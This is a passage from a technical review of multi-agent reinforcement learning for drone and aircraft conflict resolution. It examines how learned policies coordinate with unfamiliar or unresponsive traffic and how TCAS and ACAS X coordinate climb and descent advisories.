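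If the table is right, the unequal-drone runs weakly suggest bad coordination. About three-quarters of the learned policies' NMACs were between drones from different companies, although only half of the crossing pairs were. For the rule-based fleets, the share was a third. Compared with those fleets, the learned policies had about 90% fewer NMACs within companies but only 40% fewer between them. Without the control run, the results cannot show how much of this comes from the separate policies and how much from the difference in speed.

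Another reason not to treat these results as evidence about unfamiliar partners is that both companies' drones share a right-of-way convention before training begins. Each learned drone observes only the intruders that will reach the next merge or crossing before it does. The drone due second can therefore see the first and slow down for it, while the first has no information about the second. Some encounters are still ambiguous because two drones due at nearly the same time can swap order when one changes speed, but these are probably far less common than in a task where each aircraft must choose between climbing and descending. Separately trained copies of these policies might coordinate well at a first meeting, but that would be little evidence about agents without such a convention.

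### Why a rule-based partner was safer

The low NMAC counts in mixed traffic, which Sharifi and colleagues take as a sign that learned policies adapt well, are probably due in part to the other fleet following fixed rules. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2020) point out in *Determining Optimal Conflict Avoidance Manoeuvres At High Densities With Reinforcement Learning* that when several aircraft learn at once, each one's surroundings keep changing in ways that its own actions cannot explain. A policy that trains against fixed rules does not have this problem, because what it learns about the other fleet stays true throughout training.

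The learned fleet also seems to have reduced NMACs among the rule-based drones. With unequal drones, Company B's rule-based drones had 0.26 NMACs per episode among themselves when Company A used the same rules, but only 0.001 when Company A used a learned policy, although B's rules had not changed. The learned drones may have held back at the bottlenecks and left B's drones more room. The mission times fit this explanation, at least with equal drones.

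| Average mission time in minutes (A, B) | Unequal drones | Equal drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based and rule-based | 5.88, 7.13 | 5.05, 5.05 |
| Learned and rule-based | 6.58, 7.60 | 5.46, 5.02 |
| Learned and learned | 7.23, 8.94 | 7.42, 7.54 |

With equal drones, the rule-based fleet took about five minutes whichever policy the other company used. The learned fleet took 9% longer than the rule-based fleet it flew alongside. If it was slower because it gave way, the rival gained extra safety without being delayed. A company might hesitate to deploy such a policy, or might retrain it to be more assertive.

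Sharifi and colleagues call the mixed traffic less efficient than traffic with two learned policies because it earned a lower average reward. They attribute the lower reward to the rule-based method's wasteful speed changes.

Deliveries were faster in mixed traffic than with two learned fleets. With equal drones, two learned fleets needed about 7.5 minutes, 50% longer than two rule-based fleets, while the fleets in mixed traffic needed 5.46 and 5.02 minutes. Flight time has very little weight in the reward. Each three-second step deducts 0.0001 points, while a step spent 300 m from another drone deducts 0.05, the same deduction as for 25 minutes of flying. A lower reward could therefore mean mainly that the drones flew closer together, between 100 and 500 m apart. An operator who cares about delivery times would prefer mixed traffic for both safety and speed.

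Sharifi and colleagues also use the differences in mission time to assess fairness, and find that the learned equilibrium favours the company with the stronger drones. When both companies used learned policies and their drones were unequal, Company B took 24% longer than Company A. But B's drones are also slower. At top speed, the route takes the stronger drone 3.8 minutes and the weaker one 5.7, which is 49% longer. Without a baseline in which each fleet flies alone, the 24% gap does not show that B's drones gave way more often. The 9% gap in the mixed run with equal drones is better evidence of an imbalance between policies, because the aircraft are identical and the routes are almost the same length.

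### A learner among intruders with another policy

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already trained a single agent among intruders that followed a different, fixed policy.

The method starts with a table of scores for encounters between two aircraft at the same altitude, computed in much the same way as the ACAS X tables. An aircraft may turn left or right at 5 or 10 degrees per second, hold its heading, or fly freely towards its destination. When there are several intruders, the aircraft finds each action's lowest score against any of them and takes the action for which that score is highest. For example, if turning left scores −1 against one intruder and −8 against another, and turning right scores −4 and −3, the aircraft turns right because −4 is higher than −8.

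This method considers intruders one at a time, so it can miss the effect of several together. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the scores, using a simulator in which one aircraft learned and the others used the uncorrected method. The intruders also acted partly at random, usually taking a high-scoring action but sometimes taking another. The learner therefore could not rely on intruders behaving as it did, or even on their always doing the same thing in the same situation.

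They then simulated traffic over a 10 km by 10 km square, apparently with the same system on every aircraft. They counted a pass within 150 m as an NMAC. The table shows NMACs per 1,000 flight hours for the best corrected version, which considers the four closest intruders.

| Take-offs per km² per hour | No system | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
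| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 17.4 |

At the highest density, the uncorrected method was slightly worse than no avoidance system, with a risk ratio of 1.08. Its aircraft dodged so much that their routes were on average 7.7 times the direct distance, and the extra flying brought them into more encounters. The corrected version had a risk ratio of 0.20 and routes 1.6 times the direct distance.

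If every test aircraft did carry the corrected system, the learner trained only among uncorrected aircraft and was then tested among corrected copies of itself. It coped well, so an agent does not need to train with the aircraft it will later meet to be safe among them. But this was a mild test, because corrected and uncorrected aircraft choose actions using the same underlying scores and presumably tend to pass each other on the same side. The experiment did not include an intruder that prefers the opposite side, or the mix of corrected and uncorrected aircraft that a regulator would face during a gradual rollout.

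### "Heterogeneous" and "hybrid" agents

The title of Brittain and Wei's 2022 article, *Scalable Autonomous Separation Assurance with Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that it tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Brittain and colleagues describe the article, together with earlier work, as keeping aircraft apart even when the agents may have different reward functions. Brittain's 2021 dissertation, *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance*, explains the motive, which is that human and autonomous pilots may share the airspace and competing delivery companies may not know each other's objectives. Brittain therefore proposes a framework that learns how intruders behave without any communication.

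"Heterogeneous" here means that the aircraft have different goals. Such agents can learn to accommodate each other if they train together, while agents with identical goals can learn opposite conventions if they train separately, like the east-up and west-up aircraft. Varying the reward is therefore no substitute for having agents meet a policy they did not train with. Learning to recognise an intruder's intentions may still help in such an encounter, provided that the intruder behaves somewhat like those in training and its behaviour becomes clear early enough to act on.

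In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) came closer to testing a first meeting with a different policy. They also used BlueSky and the airspace over Frisco. They turned more than 38,000 simulated traffic situations into written descriptions and labelled each with the speed change prescribed by a set of rules. They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate the rules. In the second, it generated several answers for each situation, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. The reward function gave higher scores for keeping separation, respecting right of way and making cautious manoeuvres.

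In closed-loop simulations, where the models' decisions moved the drones, the model trained by imitation had far fewer NMACs than the original. The reward-trained version coordinated better in some respects but was less robust around agents with other policies. Both methods train on single decisions, so neither model was trained by flying with a particular partner. The result fits the expectation that optimising a policy for a higher score can make it depend more on familiar partners. But this is one result with one model, and the reward may have favoured manoeuvres that work badly with other policies for some unrelated reason.

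### Learned agents and geometric methods

A natural test would mix learned aircraft with aircraft that use a well-known geometric method, such as Modified Voltage Potential (MVP). As Ribeiro and colleagues explain, MVP predicts where two aircraft will be at their closest approach. It then finds the shortest displacement that would take the ownship out of the intruder's protected zone, and divides it by the time remaining to get a change in velocity. Suppose two drones must stay 50 m apart and will pass 20 m apart in 10 seconds. The ownship needs another 30 m, so it adds about 3 m/s in the direction away from the intruder. An intruder that also uses MVP does the same calculation and moves in the opposite direction. With several intruders, the ownship adds up the velocity changes calculated for each one.

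The coordination depends on the two aircraft making mirror-image changes. If a learned intruder instead shifts by 3 m/s in the same direction as the ownship, the predicted gap stays at 20 m. A second later, only nine seconds remain to gain the missing 30 m, so MVP calculates a larger change. Whether the two aircraft then resolve the conflict depends on what the learned policy does next. The end of an encounter could also cause problems. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) uses a version of MVP in which an aircraft returns to its original velocity after passing the closest point, provided that this causes no new conflict. A learned policy that was never trained with aircraft that turn back may not respond well when one does.

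Ribeiro and colleagues combine geometry and learning within each aircraft, in what they call a hybrid system. A neural network sets MVP's look-ahead time, from 0 to 300 seconds, and selects whether the aircraft changes its speed, its altitude, its speed and heading, or all three. MVP then calculates the manoeuvre. All the aircraft in a simulation get these settings from the same network, so no purely learned aircraft meets one that flies standard MVP.

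Other comparisons keep the two kinds of aircraft in separate simulations. Ribeiro (2023), in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, found that learned resolution could not yet outperform the geometric methods, which coordinate implicitly and deviate as little as possible from the planned path. Sharifi and colleagues' learned policies did outperform a baseline of if-then rules for changing speed, but this does not contradict Ribeiro's result because the baseline was not a geometric method. Neither result shows how a learned aircraft and an MVP aircraft would perform in the same airspace. Ribeiro also warns that learned methods need safeguards against unsafe actions in unfamiliar situations, and an intruder with an unfamiliar policy could easily create such a situation.

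No published test seems to mix learned and MVP aircraft in BlueSky, or to pair separation policies that were trained entirely separately. But *HOLA-Drone* (2024) tests unfamiliar partners in a drone pursuit task, where three drones chase two evaders. It measures captures and collisions when a drone works with teammates it never met in training, some of whom come from separate self-play runs with different random seeds. The test design transfers to traffic separation, but the collision rates do not, because pursuing drones must converge on a target.

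### The missing experiment

Sharifi and colleagues' set-up would need only small changes to test policies with partners they did not train with. Their five seeds produce five learned policies for Company A and five for Company B, which makes 25 possible pairs. Five of those pairs trained together, and the other 20 could be tested without further training. At 300 episodes per pair, testing those 20 would take 6,000 episodes, compared with the 50,000 that the original training runs used. The difference in results between the two groups would measure how much the policies depend on having trained with their partner.

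The results should show each pairing separately, because an average can hide the most important pattern. If training settles on one of two opposite conventions, about half the unfamiliar pairs may be almost perfect and the other half dangerous. Five seeds are also rather few to detect this. If each convention is equally likely, all five runs land on the same one with probability 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%, and the test would miss the problem. With ten seeds, the probability falls to 0.2%.

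The routes also need to change so that drones from both companies fly every one. Each merge would then bring together some pairs from the same company and some from different ones, and comparing their NMAC rates would separate the effect of company from the effect of location. Runs with one learned policy on all 20 drones would supply the missing control, and runs without any avoidance would provide the baseline for a risk ratio. Varying one company's share of the traffic from 5% to 95% would show whether the smaller fleet faces more risk per flight, as the east-up and west-up model predicts.

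MVP could then replace one fleet's policy. BlueSky accepts different resolution methods as add-ons, and the version of MVP in Ribeiro and colleagues' study can already be limited to speed changes, which suits the fixed routes over Frisco. A second round in open airspace, with turns and climbs, would be a harder test. The learned drones would have to observe more than the traffic ahead, and their observations would not determine in advance which aircraft gives way.

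## Simulations in which other aircraft do not react to learned agents

Some aircraft make no attempt to stay clear, unlike intruders with an unfamiliar policy. The pilot may not have seen the drone ahead, or a hobby drone may have no link to any traffic service. The learned system then has to resolve the conflict using only the aircraft it controls.

### A ground service that instructs part of the traffic

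*Resilient multi-agent reinforcement learning for centralised tactical conflict resolution* (Fremond, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned solver in this kind of traffic. The solver is meant to run on the ground, as a safety net within a traffic management service for drones and air taxis. It applies one shared transformer policy to each aircraft it serves. An earlier version, from *Adaptive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Solver for Tactical Conflict Resolution* (Fremond, Xu and Inalhan), sent each aircraft its own instructions, such as speed changes.

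The 2026 solver could instruct only some of the traffic. The rest included other drones and air taxis, crewed airliners and light aircraft. Fremond and colleagues call these aircraft non-cooperative, but "uninstructed" is clearer here because the solver cannot direct them, whether or not they broadcast a position.

The share of traffic that a service can instruct limits what it can achieve. If that share is p and aircraft meet at random, the service controls:

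- both aircraft in p² of pairs
- one aircraft in 2p(1 − p) of pairs
- neither aircraft in (1 − p)² of pairs

At p = 0.8, these shares are 64%, 32% and 4%. At p = 0.5, they are 25%, 50% and 25%, so even a perfect solver could not affect a quarter of the pairs.

Fremond and colleagues compared a baseline solver, trained in ideal conditions, with variants trained on information made imperfect by position errors, lost communications or faulty sensors. The most resilient variant, trained with several of these problems at once, had about a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline in tests with uninstructed traffic.

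This threefold reduction compares two learned solvers, so it is not a risk ratio, which would compare outcomes with and without a system. The reduction would be the same whether the baseline and the better variant failed to prevent 30% and 10% of the violations that would happen with no system, or 3% and 1%.

### Where the threefold reduction came from

The difference Fremond and colleagues report between the two solvers is that one trained on degraded data, so the better solver had not necessarily learned to deal with unresponsive aircraft. Training on degraded data could have led to fewer violations among uninstructed traffic in at least three ways.

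The test data were also degraded, so the better variant's advantage may have come only from handling wrong or missing positions. The advantage might have been the same if every aircraft had complied.

Another possible explanation is that training on bad data made the solver more cautious. If reported positions can be off by 50 m, a policy does better by keeping a wider margin. The extra margin also helps when an intruder fails to move aside.

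Lost communications could also have had a more direct effect, by giving the solver practice with unresponsive traffic. If some instructions never arrived during training, the aircraft concerned would have flown on as before and looked to their neighbours just like uninstructed aircraft.

A designer would want to know which of these explanations is right before adding unresponsive aircraft to the training. Adding them might bring a large further improvement if the gain came from better handling of bad data, but might help little if lost instructions had already provided practice with such aircraft.

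Four solvers would be enough to test this. Two would train on perfect data and two on degraded data, and one solver in each pair would train with uninstructed aircraft. All four would then be tested on perfect data with uninstructed aircraft present. A simpler test could use the drones of Zongo and colleagues, which have already learned to withstand false positions, and place them among intruders that fly straight on. If they did better than drones trained on accurate positions, caution would be a likely reason, because they trained only with aircraft that flew the shared policy.

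### Static and dynamic intent

An aircraft's intent is its planned route or the manoeuvre it is about to make. Static intent usually means that an intruder keeps to one plan, in the simplest case a straight line at constant speed, and dynamic intent that it changes its plan during the flight.

If a light aircraft flying at 60 m/s holds its course, it has only one possible position 20 seconds from now. If it might begin a standard turn of 3 degrees per second, it could be up to about 570 m to either side of that course. This uncertainty grows faster than linearly with time, from about 150 m after 10 seconds, roughly the 500 ft of the classic NMAC definition, to more than 1,100 m after 30 seconds.

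Moving 300 m aside may be enough to avoid an intruder that flies straight, but if the intruder then turns the same way, the maneuver may induce an NMAC. Random turns by the intruder can also remove a conflict by chance, but the ownship cannot rely on this.

Birds and hobby drones are extreme cases. In *Urban Air Traffic Management for Collision Avoidance with Non-Cooperative Airspace Users*, Panchal, Metz and colleagues (2022) point out that both can change speed and direction quickly, and that nobody knows how either will react to an approaching air taxi. They expect drones, but not birds, to follow right-of-way rules. They also note that many avoidance methods for uncrewed aircraft account only for fixed obstacles or aircraft that hardly change their path.

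Ribeiro notes that intruders are harder to predict when they are avoiding each other, and that this makes the ownship's manoeuvres less effective.

Fremond and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their best variant remained robust in a mix of instructed and uninstructed aircraft with static intent, but showed a modest weakness when the traffic was entirely uninstructed and had dynamic intent. "Entirely" presumably excludes the aircraft under the solver's control, since otherwise it would have had none to control.

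However, the harder case combined dynamic intent with fewer aircraft that could help the solver, and either difference may have caused the weakness. Separating their effects would require testing mixed traffic with dynamic intent and entirely uninstructed traffic with static intent.

*A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) provides evidence on the harm a wrong prediction can do. Its aircraft used planners, which work out each move during the flight by simulating what might happen next, rather than trained agents. About 30 to 40 air taxis at a time flew between landing sites, and a pass within 150 m counted as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

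One planner tried many sequences of turns and chose the move with the best average outcome. Of its three versions, the first assumed that intruders would hold their course, the second assumed that they would turn at random, and the third received every other aircraft's planned moves. Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were rarest with the third version and most common with the second, even though the simulated intruders were constantly turning.

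Bertram and colleagues' own algorithm also modeled random turns, but it performed nearly as well as the version with perfect knowledge. This may be because it treated each place that an intruder might reach as a hazard and rated a position by its worst hazard. The other planner averaged over possible futures, which can make a move look good if it is safe in most of them but disastrous in a few.

Results seemed to get worse when the algorithm predicted intruders' moves more than 45 seconds ahead, possibly because it then treated too much of the airspace as dangerous.

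Every aircraft in this simulation ran the same planner, so all the intruders were responsive. Bertram and Wei used an earlier form of the algorithm in a 2020 paper on cooperative and non-cooperative collision avoidance. According to Bertram and colleagues, that form planned as if intruders would keep their current heading and speed.

### What is lost when one aircraft holds its course

Suppose two drones are due to reach a merge point at the same moment and need to be 300 m apart. If a service slows one by 5 m/s and speeds up the other by 5 m/s, the gap grows at 10 m/s and reaches 300 m in 30 seconds. If only one drone responds, this takes 60 seconds. With 45 seconds' warning, the service can resolve the conflict only if both drones respond.

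Other conflicts become impossible to solve. A drone that can change only its speed, with a maximum of 30 m/s, cannot escape an aircraft approaching from behind on the same route at 40 m/s. Only the faster aircraft can prevent the conflict, by slowing down or leaving the route.

Some of what a policy learns by training with copies of itself may also stop being useful when other aircraft do not react. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* describes a separation policy that learned to anticipate encounters, adjust speed smoothly and coordinate implicitly with nearby traffic, and that had a near-zero NMAC rate. Anticipation still helps when an intruder holds its course, but the policy can no longer coordinate with it. The overall NMAC rate does not measure how much anticipation and coordination each contributed to safety.

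Crewed aircraft leave even less time to resolve a conflict because they are faster. If a service detects a conflict at 3 km, two drones flying head-on at 30 m/s each would meet in 50 seconds. A drone at that speed and an airliner at 250 knots would meet in about 19 seconds. The service needs part of that time to detect the conflict, choose an instruction and send it.

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are due to reach a crossing at the same time, and the drone slows by 10 m/s five seconds after the service notices the conflict. With 30 seconds' warning, the drone is 250 m short of the crossing when the light aircraft passes. With 15 seconds' warning, it is 100 m short, within the 500 ft threshold.

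Fremond and colleagues simulated drones flying together with airliners and light aircraft. Ground-based conflict resolution had too little time to react when its look-ahead was short. They conclude that adding drones to the existing classes of airspace is still dangerous under those conditions. A longer look-ahead would give the drones more time, but it would also require predicting crewed aircraft further ahead, when their possible positions are more spread out.

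### Simulated pilots at three levels of reasoning

An older line of work made the crewed aircraft learn instead. In 2017 and 2018, a group at Bilkent University in Turkey objected that simulations of drones in crewed traffic usually gave the pilots a fixed response. Musavi (2017) gives two examples in *A Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. One study assumed that pilots would always follow a set of separation manoeuvres, and another assumed that the intruder would hold its path while the drone moved.

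*A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz, 2018) models pilots using level-k reasoning, an idea from game theory. A level-0 pilot ignores everyone else and keeps a constant heading and pitch. A level-1 pilot does whatever works best if all the others are at level 0, and a level-2 pilot does whatever works best if all the others are at level 1.

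Musavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to obtain the two higher levels. They trained one agent among aircraft that all flew at level 0 to produce a level-1 pilot, then trained another among level-1 pilots to produce a level-2 pilot. At each decision, a pilot could turn 45 degrees left or right, pitch up or down by 10 degrees, or carry on. The reward penalised collisions, losses of separation, flying towards an intruder and straying from the planned path.

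Musavi and colleagues put 188 crewed aircraft and three large drones in an airspace of 600 by 300 km, using flight data recorded over Colorado in March 2015. Ten per cent of the pilots were at level 0, 60% at level 1 and 30% at level 2. These shares came from laboratory games, and they warn that the shares may not match real pilots in conflicts. The drones followed one of two published avoidance algorithms and did not learn.

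The simulation compared three ways of assigning responsibility:

- Only the crewed aircraft manoeuvred, and the drones flew on with their avoidance switched off.
- Only the drones manoeuvred, and the crewed aircraft kept their headings.
- Both manoeuvred.

With both avoidance algorithms, separation violations (passes within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically) were fewest when both the crewed aircraft and the drones manoeuvred. Each group also made smaller detours than when it did all the avoiding.

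In this simulation, the benefit of having both aircraft avoid each other outweighed the risk that they would choose incompatible manoeuvres. This is some evidence against requiring drones to do all the avoiding.

The strength of this evidence depends on which violations the comparison counted. The text describes the safety measure as violations between all aircraft, crewed or not, but the chart label mentions only violations between crewed aircraft and drones. The 188 crewed aircraft form 17,578 pairs with each other and only 564 pairs with drones. If the measure covered every pair, the drones-only case would look bad largely because the crewed aircraft, told to hold their headings, could not avoid each other.

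### A policy that expects others to fly straight

Musavi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random encounters between two crewed aircraft. These encounters bear more directly on learned agents, because training an agent against intruders that never react produces a level-1 pilot.

When pilots could notice each other at 10 nautical miles, a pilot who met another one level below lost separation in 11.9% of encounters. No manoeuvre could have prevented most of these losses. When both pilots were at the same level, they lost separation in 41.2% of encounters, because each had learned to respond to a different kind of pilot from the one it met. In one example, two level-1 pilots flying towards each other at different altitudes manoeuvred into a violation that a level-1 pilot had avoided against a straight-flying aircraft.

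The remedy was to have the pilot switch level with a probability of 50% if a conflict persisted after a manoeuvre. One pilot could then switch while the other did not, breaking the deadlock. In encounters that could be resolved, this reduced violations from 11.1% to 2.6%.

These percentages are hard to reconcile. If the 11.1% is part of the 41.2%, about 30% of encounters between pilots at the same level were impossible to resolve, compared with about 10% for the other pairings. But whether an encounter can be resolved should depend on where the aircraft start, not on how the pilots think, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

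### What a single-agent test measures

Most tests with unresponsive intruders have only one learning aircraft. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary of Boeing and the University of Illinois trained an agent to steer around a single intruder that neither reacted nor changed its plan. The agent knew the intruder's exact position, speed and heading. Training took about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying.

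In more than 10,000 random test encounters, the agent avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, it had started so close to the intruder that the conflict was probably unavoidable. Osipychev and colleagues consider the failure rate too high for the system to work alone and say it needs a safety layer. The team also demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna in 2021.

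The agent produces a complete route of 20 waypoints covering the next 400 seconds. This is sensible if the intruder flies straight, but a real pilot could make several turns in that time. A separate monitor can trigger a new route, but the 98% figure does not show how well repeated replanning would work against an intruder that keeps turning.

Adding intruders makes the task harder but does not make any of them less predictable. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) places one agent among about 36 aircraft on 12 airways, at up to three altitudes. The agent has to find gaps in dense traffic, but each intruder cruises along its airway at constant speed and does not respond to the agent.

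A single-agent test therefore covers only encounters in which one of the two aircraft has the system. This matters more as the system spreads. Suppose a share p of all aircraft carry it, and let r₁ be its risk ratio against a straight-flying intruder and r₂ its risk ratio against a copy of itself. If aircraft meet at random and conflicts are equally likely with each kind, the risk ratio for an aircraft that carries the system is

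(1 − p) r₁ + p r₂

The values in the table are invented. The system trained among intruders that fly straight has r₁ = 0.1, but its r₂ is 0.4 because two copies of it can choose conflicting maneuvers. The system trained among copies of itself has r₂ = 0.02, but its r₁ is 0.4 because it relies on the other aircraft to help.

| Share of aircraft with the system | Trained among straight-flying intruders | Trained among copies |
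|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.06 |

With these values, the system that passed a single-agent test protects its first users well but becomes less effective as more aircraft adopt it. The system trained among copies becomes more effective with adoption, so its first users bear most of the risk. A regulator who saw only one kind of test could badly misjudge either system.

Varying the share of equipped aircraft within one simulation, as Brittain and colleagues did, helps because it includes both kinds of pair, as well as the encounters among three or more aircraft that the formula leaves out. Intruders that change course unpredictably would still need a separate test.

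### Instructions that pilots delay or refuse

A tool for air traffic controllers faces another version of the problem, because it can instruct every aircraft but cannot make the pilots obey. *Self-Prioritizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Conflict Resolution in Air Traffic Control* (Nilsson et al., 2025) comes close to testing this situation but does not. Its aim was a learned system whose instructions a controller could realistically relay by radio.

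In the simulator, 10 to 20 aircraft fly at the same altitude through a square sector 120 nautical miles wide. Every five seconds, the network proposes a turn for each aircraft and gives it a priority. The simulator carries out only the turn with the highest priority, and none if all the priorities are negative. This rule reduced turns per aircraft from 93 to 100, when all the aircraft could turn at every step, to 1.7 to 2.7. Losses of separation were only slightly more common.

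At any moment, all the aircraft but one fly straight. This resembles partly controlled traffic, except that the system can choose any aircraft at the next step, and the chosen aircraft always turns at once. In partly controlled traffic, the aircraft that most needs to turn may be one the system can never move. Nilsson and colleagues leave pilots' reaction times and pilots who reject instructions to future work.

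The priority rule could work poorly when pilots ignore instructions. If a pilot ignores an instruction to turn, the conflict remains five seconds later and the network receives almost the same input, so it may give the same aircraft top priority again. Because only one instruction is available at each step, one unresponsive pilot could repeatedly take it up while other conflicts wait. The network might learn to instruct the other aircraft in the conflict instead, but only if its training included refusals and its inputs showed that an earlier instruction had failed.

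Nilsson and colleagues also trained a system that could turn several aircraft at once but acted only every 20 seconds. It had considerably more losses of separation than a similar system that acted every five seconds. A delay in giving an instruction differs from a pilot's delay in following it, but the aircraft continue towards each other during both.

A small change to the simulator would be enough to test this directly. It could drop each instruction with some probability or delay it by a random number of steps, and mark a few aircraft as never responding. Random and permanent refusals are worth testing in separate runs, because repeating an instruction may work when refusals are random but only wastes time when an aircraft never responds.

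## How TCAS and ACAS X make two aircraft manoeuvre in opposite directions

Two airliners on a collision course can avoid each other if one climbs and the other descends, but they must agree on which does which. TCAS coordinates this by sending the other aircraft a short radio message that rules out one of the two directions. The message works whatever algorithm chose the direction, so aircraft with ACAS X can coordinate with aircraft that carry TCAS.

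### The message and the tie-break

According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and selects the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation. In their example, the aircraft needs 400 ft of separation. Stopping its climb would leave too little, but descending at 1,500 ft per minute would leave enough, so TCAS advises that rate instead of 2,500 ft per minute.

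Coordination affects only the choice of direction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic management organisation, describes the sequence:

1. Before choosing a direction, the system checks whether a message has arrived from the other aircraft.
2. If no message has arrived, it chooses the direction that best suits the geometry. If one has, it chooses the direction that the message leaves open.
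3. It gives its crew the advisory and sends the other aircraft a message that excludes the same direction. An aircraft with a climb advisory, for instance, sends "do not pass above".
4. It repeats the message at least once a second for as long as it treats the other aircraft as a threat.

The messages travel between the aircraft's Mode S transponders, each of which has its own 24-bit address. The messages carry no position, speed or planned climb rate. The receiving aircraft notes the message but sends no reply. Each system sets the strength of its advisory independently. EUROCONTROL remarks that the word "coordination" is misleading because each aircraft only transmits its intended manoeuvre.

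Usually one system detects the threat slightly before the other, and the second system then chooses the opposite direction. Occasionally both alert at the same moment and pick the same direction. The aircraft with the lower address then keeps its advisory, and the other reverses its own on the next cycle, a second later. The standards call these aircraft master and slave, while Katz and colleagues call them leader and follower. If the follower alerts first, the leader's first advisory has to be compatible with the follower's.

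Often only one aircraft has to choose a direction. In European radar data that EUROCONTROL cites, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory in 80% of encounters, and both did in 16%. A typical case is an aircraft climbing towards another in level flight. The climbing aircraft gets an advisory first, and if its crew responds promptly, the level aircraft needs none.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) states that there was no known case of two coordinated TCAS units issuing incompatible advisories. This is consistent with the Überlingen collision, because it concerns the advisories the systems issued and not how the crews flew.

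### One encounter, second by second

Asmar's work, a master's thesis at MIT, tested how ACAS X could use the same messages. One simulated encounter shows the tie-break at work:

- At 18 seconds, a climb at 1,500 ft per minute has the lowest cost in both aircraft's tables. Both crews receive a climb advisory, and both aircraft send "do not climb".
- At 19 seconds, the follower has the leader's message. It looks up its costs as usual, then sets the cost of every upward advisory to infinity. The cheapest one left is a descent at 1,500 ft per minute. The leader, in this basic version, disregards the follower's message and keeps its climb.
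- At about 22 seconds, the follower's crew starts to descend, and a second later the leader's crew starts to climb. Asmar's simulated pilots respond five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one.

The follower's crew gets two contradictory instructions a second apart, but the aircraft has not yet started to manoeuvre when the second one arrives, so the mistake does not change its altitude. The effect would be much larger if the message took ten seconds to arrive, because both aircraft would already be climbing.

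### How much the message helps

Asmar simulated about 1.3 million encounters between two ACAS X aircraft, generated by a statistical model based on American radar data. Every encounter appeared twice, the second time with the flight paths swapped, so that neither path was more likely to belong to the leader. The simulated sensors had the same errors as standard TCAS equipment, and all pilots complied. Asmar used the classic definition of an NMAC.

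The table also gives the induced risk ratio, which is the number of induced NMACs divided by the number of NMACs without any system.

| Scheme | Risk ratio | Induced risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 0.0533 | 0.0313 |
| Basic forced cooperation | 0.00658 | 0.00456 |
| With three improvements | 0.00292 | 0.00196 |
| Full scheme, with a fourth | 0.00185 | 0.00101 |

In traffic that would produce 10,000 NMACs without any avoidance system, 533 would remain if both aircraft in each encounter used ACAS X without coordinating, and 313 of those would be caused by ACAS X. The basic coordination message reduces the total to 66, and the full coordination scheme reduces it to about 19, of which 10 are caused by ACAS X.

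In the same thesis, ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.015 against an intruder with a modern transponder and no avoidance system, which is lower than the figure for two uncoordinated systems. The two sets of encounters differ, so the comparison is rough, but adding a second system without coordination seems to have made the pair less safe than a single system would have.

These results are also relevant to *a*, which is how often the direction is open in the model of two conventions. Basic coordination prevented a number of NMACs equal to about 5% of those expected with no system, but *a* could be quite different from 5%, because two aircraft may start in the same direction and still miss each other, or one may reverse in time.

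The four improvements deal with particular weaknesses of the basic scheme.

In the basic scheme, the leader can ignore a follower that alerted first. If the follower has been climbing for three seconds when the leader also chooses to climb, the follower must reverse, and its climb will have made the conflict worse. Asmar's first change makes the leader's initial advisory compatible with the follower's, as TCAS already does.

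The leader's logic may still favour a change of direction later. A second modification penalises any advisory that conflicts with the follower's message, without forbidding it. This avoids some reversals but makes the leader slower to react if the follower's crew is not doing what its message announced.

A third problem arises when the follower has to give up its advisory after a tie. The next-best option may be no advisory at all, so the crew would hear "climb", then that the conflict was over, then "descend". Asmar heavily penalises declaring the conflict over at that point, so the follower switches directly to the opposite direction.

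The last change in the full scheme penalises switching an advisory for a while after a message arrives, unless the intruder is clearly moving in the wrong direction. The ACAS X table assumes that the intruder has no avoidance system, so it does not account for the other aircraft manoeuvring in response to an advisory. Without the penalty, when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the logic may switch its own advisory because the intruder has not yet climbed, before the other crew has had time to respond.

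Asmar introduced the first three changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Together they cut the risk ratio by 56%, and the fourth cut the remainder by 37%.

Asmar also tried a more thorough approach, which builds the messages into the optimisation, with separate costs for an intruder that has an upward advisory, a downward one or none. This increased the number of situations in the table from 15.1 million to 75.5 million but lowered the risk ratio of the full scheme only from 0.00185 to 0.00183. Asmar recommends the version that adjusts the costs during flight.

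### Why identical logic is not enough

Two aircraft that use the same ACAS X table still need a message to coordinate their manoeuvres, because the table can give both the same advisory. Suppose both are in level flight at exactly the same altitude. ACAS X describes the vertical side of an encounter by the relative altitude, the two vertical rates, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the advisory already in force. These values are the same for both aircraft, so both climb or both descend. A better table would also give them matching advisories, but their transponder addresses differ and can be used to tell them apart.
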